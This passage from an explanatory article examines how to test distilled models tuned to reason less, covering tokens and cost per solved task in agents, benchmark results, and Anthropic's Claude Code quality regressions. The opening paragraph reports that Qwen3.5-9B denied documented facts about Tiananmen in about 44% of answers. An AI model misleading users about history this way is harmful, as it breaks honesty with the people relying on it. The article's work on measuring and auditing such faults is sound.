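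A tester checking a model such as Jackrong's, which was trained on reconstructed Claude reasoning, should therefore run three models on the same prompts: the teacher, the base model and the derivative. If the derivative has moved from its base model towards the teacher, it has probably inherited the trait. In self-distillation the teacher is the base model, so the usual comparison with the base model covers inherited traits but can't reveal a fault that both models share. Qwick's base model is Qwen3.5-9B, whose answers denied documented facts about 44% of the time in Conmy's test. Qwick could behave exactly like Qwen3.5-9B, and so pass every regression test, while still misleading users about Tiananmen. CTGT has published its questions, scoring rubric and code, so anyone can check for this.

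## Testing in agents and in everyday use

Almost every saving reported so far comes from questions that a model answers in one go. An agent instead calls the model many times for a single task. On each turn, the model reads the record of the work so far, reasons, and takes an action such as running a command, and the software adds the result to the record. A model that reasons less on each turn can therefore use more tokens overall if it needs more turns to finish.

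### Fewer tokens per turn, more turns

*The Reasoning Tax* gives a formula for how the record grows when the software keeps everything the model writes:

input at turn *k* = starting input + all tokens the model generated on turns 1 to *k* − 1

On every turn, an agent's model rereads the record of earlier turns, including tool results. Shorter reasoning therefore also reduces input tokens on later turns, unless the software discards the reasoning after each turn. Even then, each extra turn adds input because the model rereads the rest of the record.

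Stored input tokens are cheap, but agents reread a great many of them. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper*, Smékal (2026) made 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3 on five software repairs. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens and 51.1% of the cost. The server had already stored 96.3% of the input, and the shares imply that a stored input token cost about a fiftieth as much as an output token.

To apply those prices, suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, and on each turn writes a 200-token command and gets 1,300 tokens back. The tuned model uses half as many reasoning tokens per turn as the original.

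| | Base model | Derivative, same number of turns | Derivative, six more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Reasoning tokens per turn | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Output tokens | 21,000 | 13,500 | 16,200 |
| Input tokens read | 1,170,000 | 1,061,250 | 1,462,500 |
| Cost relative to the base model | 100% | 78% | 102% |

Six extra turns cancel the whole saving, even though the derivative still writes 23% fewer tokens. The example ignores the higher price of reading a token for the first time, but including it barely changes the result. In Smékal's solved runs, the number of turns and the cost had a correlation of 0.95 on logarithmic scales.

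Whether less reasoning leads to more turns depends on the model and the task. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools with meaningless names and reassigned a quarter of the names after each task. On the later tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 took an average of 43 actions at low effort and 37 at high. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reported the opposite pattern in tests of Claude Code's effort settings on 25 hard software repairs. Going from low to xhigh added 23 to 30 turns per task and multiplied the cost by 2.4 to 4.5. For Claude Opus 5, each solved task cost $0.75 at low effort, $1.89 at high and $3.62 at xhigh, and the extra effort brought no clear gain in tasks solved.

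Long reasoning can also use up an agent's turns. *CLASHarness* (2026) gave ten models 20 steps to operate a computer. Raising reasoning effort from low to high helped five models, made no clear difference to four and cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate from 13.5% to 3.0%. Gemini got stuck in repetitive reasoning and hit the step limit in 91.9% of its failed rounds. A tuned version that loops less could do better than its base model on such a test.

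*Reason Wide, Not Deep* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B, the base model of ThinkingCap, with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning isn't always worthwhile in an agent.

| Benchmark | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 77.3%, 9,232 output tokens | 82.7%, 991 |
| SSB-Verified (spreadsheets) | 56.0%, 2,826 | 64.0%, 2,432 |
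| τ²-bench telecom (customer service) | 93.3%, 6,058 | 88.3%, 985 |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 63.3%, 4,124 | 60.0%, 1,058 |

Each benchmark had only 40 or 50 tasks, run three times, so most of the gaps in accuracy could be chance. The gaps in tokens on three of the four benchmarks are far too large to be chance. A tuned model that halved the reasoning on ALFWorld would still write over four times as much as the base model with its reasoning switched off, so an agent test needs to include the base model with reasoning off as well as at a lower effort setting.

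A model can also save tokens by choosing when to reason. *When Should Agents Think* (2026) trained agents to skip reasoning on some turns, which cut reasoning tokens by 32% to 80% on four benchmarks and kept performance within 1.4 points of standard training. On two of the four, average reasoning length rose on the turns where the agents did reason, even though total reasoning fell.

### The price of a solved task

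The measure that takes all this into account is

tokens per solved task = tokens used in all runs, solved or not ÷ number of tasks solved

Cost per solved task and time per solved task are calculated the same way, by dividing the total money or hours spent by the number of tasks solved. The total has to include failed runs because they also use the user's money and time. For someone who can recognise a failure and try again, the result is roughly the money or time needed to get one task done.

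Failed runs can cost more than successful ones. *WildClawBench* (2026) lists the score, time and cost of a single run of Claude Opus 4.6 on each of ten office tasks. The model scored 0 on a bibliography task after 15 minutes, 80 tool calls and $3.93, and 100 on a scheduling task after 16 calls and $1.40. If a score of 90 or more counts as solved, the model solved four of the ten tasks, at an average cost of $1.97. All ten runs together cost $19.50, so the cost per solved task was $4.87 with the failed runs included, about two and a half times as much.

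Leaving out failures would especially understate the token use of a model that reasons too little. In the test by Toh and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 output tokens per solved task at low effort, compared with 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. At low effort it kept calling tools it had already tried, and it reached the limit of 100 actions per task in eight of 20 episodes, compared with one episode at medium effort and none at high.

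Tokens per solved task can look good even when a model fails most of its tasks. In the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro used between 3,332 and 3,382 tokens per solved task at every effort setting, but it finished only 10% of its episodes at low effort, compared with 90% at high. Its failed episodes used few tokens because it gave up early.

### ThinkingCap as an agent

ThinkingCap saved least on its agent benchmark, Claw-Eval, where reasoning fell by 25.2%, from 919 tokens per task to 689. The average score fell by 2.6 points. If the score is the share of tasks solved, reasoning tokens per solved task fell by 23%, from 1,056 to 816.

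The base model reasons so little on these tasks that there isn't much to save. At Smékal's prices, 230 output tokens cost about as much as 11,500 stored input tokens, so one extra turn that rereads a record of that length would cancel the saving. Unlike Caveman, which has two timed game tasks, BottleCap AI reports no turns, input tokens or times for Claw-Eval, so readers can't tell from the table whether the agent became cheaper.

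Daily News' *90-Run Benchmark Compares ThinkingCap, Fable Fusion, and Stock Qwen3.6-27B* describes an outside test from July 2026. The tester compared ThinkingCap, another fine-tune called Fable Fusion and the unmodified base model over 90 agent runs on one RTX 5090 graphics card. Each run had its own isolated workspace, and the tester traced what the model did. ThinkingCap used 34% fewer reasoning tokens and was fastest on most tasks. It had the runs that used the least compute, but also the failures that used the most, in which it pursued errors that didn't exist. Fable Fusion investigated problems well but made up facts. The base model was the most reliable.

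The 34% lies between BottleCap AI's figure for agent tasks and its 45.8% average, so the outside test supports the claim that ThinkingCap thinks less. It gives less support to the claim that nothing was lost. Daily News doesn't report the tasks, the success rates or the spread of costs. If the tester divided the runs evenly, each model had 30, and a difference such as 27 successes against 24 could easily be due to chance.

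Invented numbers show why expensive failures matter even when they are rare.

| | Base model | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 30 | 30 |
| Solved | 27 | 24 |
| Tokens per solved run | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Tokens per failed run | 40,000 | 150,000 |
| Tokens per solved task, failures included | 44,400 | 57,500 |

With the derivative model, the median run uses half as many tokens and four in five runs are cheaper, but the cost per solved task is 29% higher. A tester who published only the median, or only the successful runs, would recommend the wrong model.

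### Other tests of similar models

Few people other than the makers seem to have retested these derivatives, and some of those who have are close to the makers. In *Qwopus3.6-27B v1-preview*, Hessling tested an early version of Jackrong's model with the same 16 prompts and hardware as an earlier test of the base model. He discloses that he was working with Jackrong on the next version.

In *Trading Accuracy for Efficiency*, Marie, who has no such tie on record, compared an earlier model in the series with Qwen3.5-27B. Jackrong's model page, *Qwopus3.5-27B-v3*, cites the same results and says the model matches or beats the base model on most tasks with far fewer tokens. It also mentions an accuracy gap of about four points, which narrows to about two when each model gets four attempts. The two accounts agree on the token savings but give different weight to the accuracy loss.

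Jackrong argues for using such a model in agents because an agent should think briefly, act early and correct itself from the results, instead of working everything out beforehand. That is plausible when mistakes do little harm and are easy to detect, as when a program fails. The research Jackrong cites found that models improve when they reflect on a failure and try again, but it doesn't follow that they should think less before the first attempt. The page's own test, HumanEval, consists of single programming questions, so it has no bearing on the argument. Turns and cost per solved task would be relevant measures.

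*QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026) reports that a developer's own fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B did worse than the base model. The developer trained them on recorded sessions in which stronger models had completed programming tasks. The aim was to improve the model's work as an agent rather than to make it briefer, but the training resembles the distillation behind Jackrong's models. The developer ran each version once on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, using a simple agent program called Pi.

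| Version | Solved, of 89 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 38 |
| Trained on sessions without reasoning | 25 |
| Trained on sessions with full reasoning | 36 |

The first loss is nearly three standard errors by the rule of thumb for paired differences, which is large enough to be real. The developer saw failed tool calls and reasoning loops in that version. The second loss, of two tasks, means nothing by itself, and that version had one hour per task while the base model had three. This version broke tasks down and checked its work better, but when stuck it kept exploring until time ran out.

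The agent program affected results as much as the training did. The base model solved 38 tasks in Pi, 31 in Codex CLI and 22 in OpenHands. In OpenHands, a derivative trained without reasoning solved 31 tasks, compared with the base model's 22, though the two ran at different precision. A result from one agent program is weak evidence about another, so it makes sense to test a model in the program where it will be used.

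### What happened in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is the best-documented case of a product that began to think less and got worse. The models' weights didn't change, so it isn't a test of a derivative model, but Anthropic faced the same trade-off between speed and quality at a much larger scale. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, April 2026) traces a month of complaints to three changes.

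| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because high effort sometimes took so long that the program looked frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic later reversed the change, setting the default to xhigh for Opus 4.7 and high for the other models.

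The second change was meant to save money. When a session had been idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, since the server would have to reread the whole record anyway. A bug made it delete the reasoning on every later turn. The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself. Anthropic believes the bug also made the server reread input it should have had stored, which used up people's allowances faster.

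The instruction to write less limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. It did not limit the reasoning. Anthropic found no loss in several weeks of internal testing. It later ran a wider set of tests, removing the lines of its instructions one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction immediately.

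The three problems affected different users at different times, so to outsiders they looked like a vague general decline, and at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish the reports from ordinary complaints. Users speculated that the company was saving computing power for other models, which Anthropic denied, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Anthropic says it found the faults through users' reports, especially those with reproducible examples. It has since promised wider tests for each model, a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that could reduce intelligence.

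### Adopting a derivative

An operator who wants to replace a base model with a version tuned to think less can start by rerunning old tasks on both, in the same agent program and with the same limits on turns and time. The test should also include a third candidate, the base model at a lower effort setting or with an instruction to be brief.

The tasks should include some that the base model sometimes fails. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) ran Opus 5 at five effort levels on two large programming tasks and got the same score at every level, because the model already solved both at its default level. Such tasks can't show whether accuracy rises with more effort, but they can show differences in cost. On one of them, the highest setting cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. The researchers had picked the second task because the model seemed to miss two of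 its 31 checks, but both misses turned out to be faults in the checker. Testers should therefore check a few failures by hand before blaming either model.

One run per task isn't enough for a reliable comparison. Smékal found that repeated runs of the same task at the same setting typically varied in cost by a factor of 1.34 (one standard deviation). With that much variation, the costs of two models run once each on the same task could differ by a factor of about 2.2 through chance alone. Running twenty tasks five times each would reduce the uncertainty in the average to about 8%. It would be somewhat higher for tasks that often fail, since four of Smékal's five tasks were nearly always solved. Which tasks get solved also varies between runs. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, six of the ten tasks that only one effort setting had solved were solved by both on a rerun.

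The operator can then compare the models by solved tasks per hour and cost per solved task. Both leave out what a failure costs the person who has to deal with it, which is often more than the model does. The most that the failure rate can rise before the switch loses money is

largest acceptable rise in failures = saving per task ÷ cost of a failure

If the derivative saves 20 cents per task and each failure costs $10 because someone spends ten minutes finding and repairing it, the savings cover at most two extra failures per hundred tasks. This is the non-inferiority margin again, measured in money instead of tokens. For an agent doing skilled work, the margin will often be so small that a few dozen tasks can't show whether the derivative stays within it.

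If the derivative passes, it can next run on live tasks beside the base model, while users still get the base model's work. Agents that send messages or change files need a separate copy of the environment, or they will act twice on each task. A small, randomly chosen share of users can then move to the derivative. The rest stay on the base model for comparison, which avoids the difficulty Anthropic had in telling a real decline from the usual level of complaints. It also helps to change nothing else during the test.

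Keeping the base model available as a fallback limits the tokens wasted on long failed runs. In the invented example above, suppose the software stops any derivative run at 60,000 tokens and gives the task to the base model, which uses its usual 40,000 and solves half of the tasks it takes over. The total then falls to 1.08 million tokens for 27 solved tasks, or 40,000 each. That is as many tasks as the base model solved alone, with 10% fewer tokens. This limit catches only runs that go on too long. If a run ends promptly with wrong work, an automatic check, such as a test suite, or a user has to catch the error.

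For that reason the figures to watch after release are the ones that move when work is wrong:

- how often users correct the agent, undo its changes or ask again
- retries and repeated tool calls per task
- turns per task, and the share of runs that reach a limit
- the share of input that the server has in store, which would have exposed Anthropic's bug

An operator should record all of these for the base model for at least a few weeks before switching to the tuned one. Otherwise, if corrections are frequent after the switch, the operator can't tell whether the tuned model caused them or whether they were just as frequent before.
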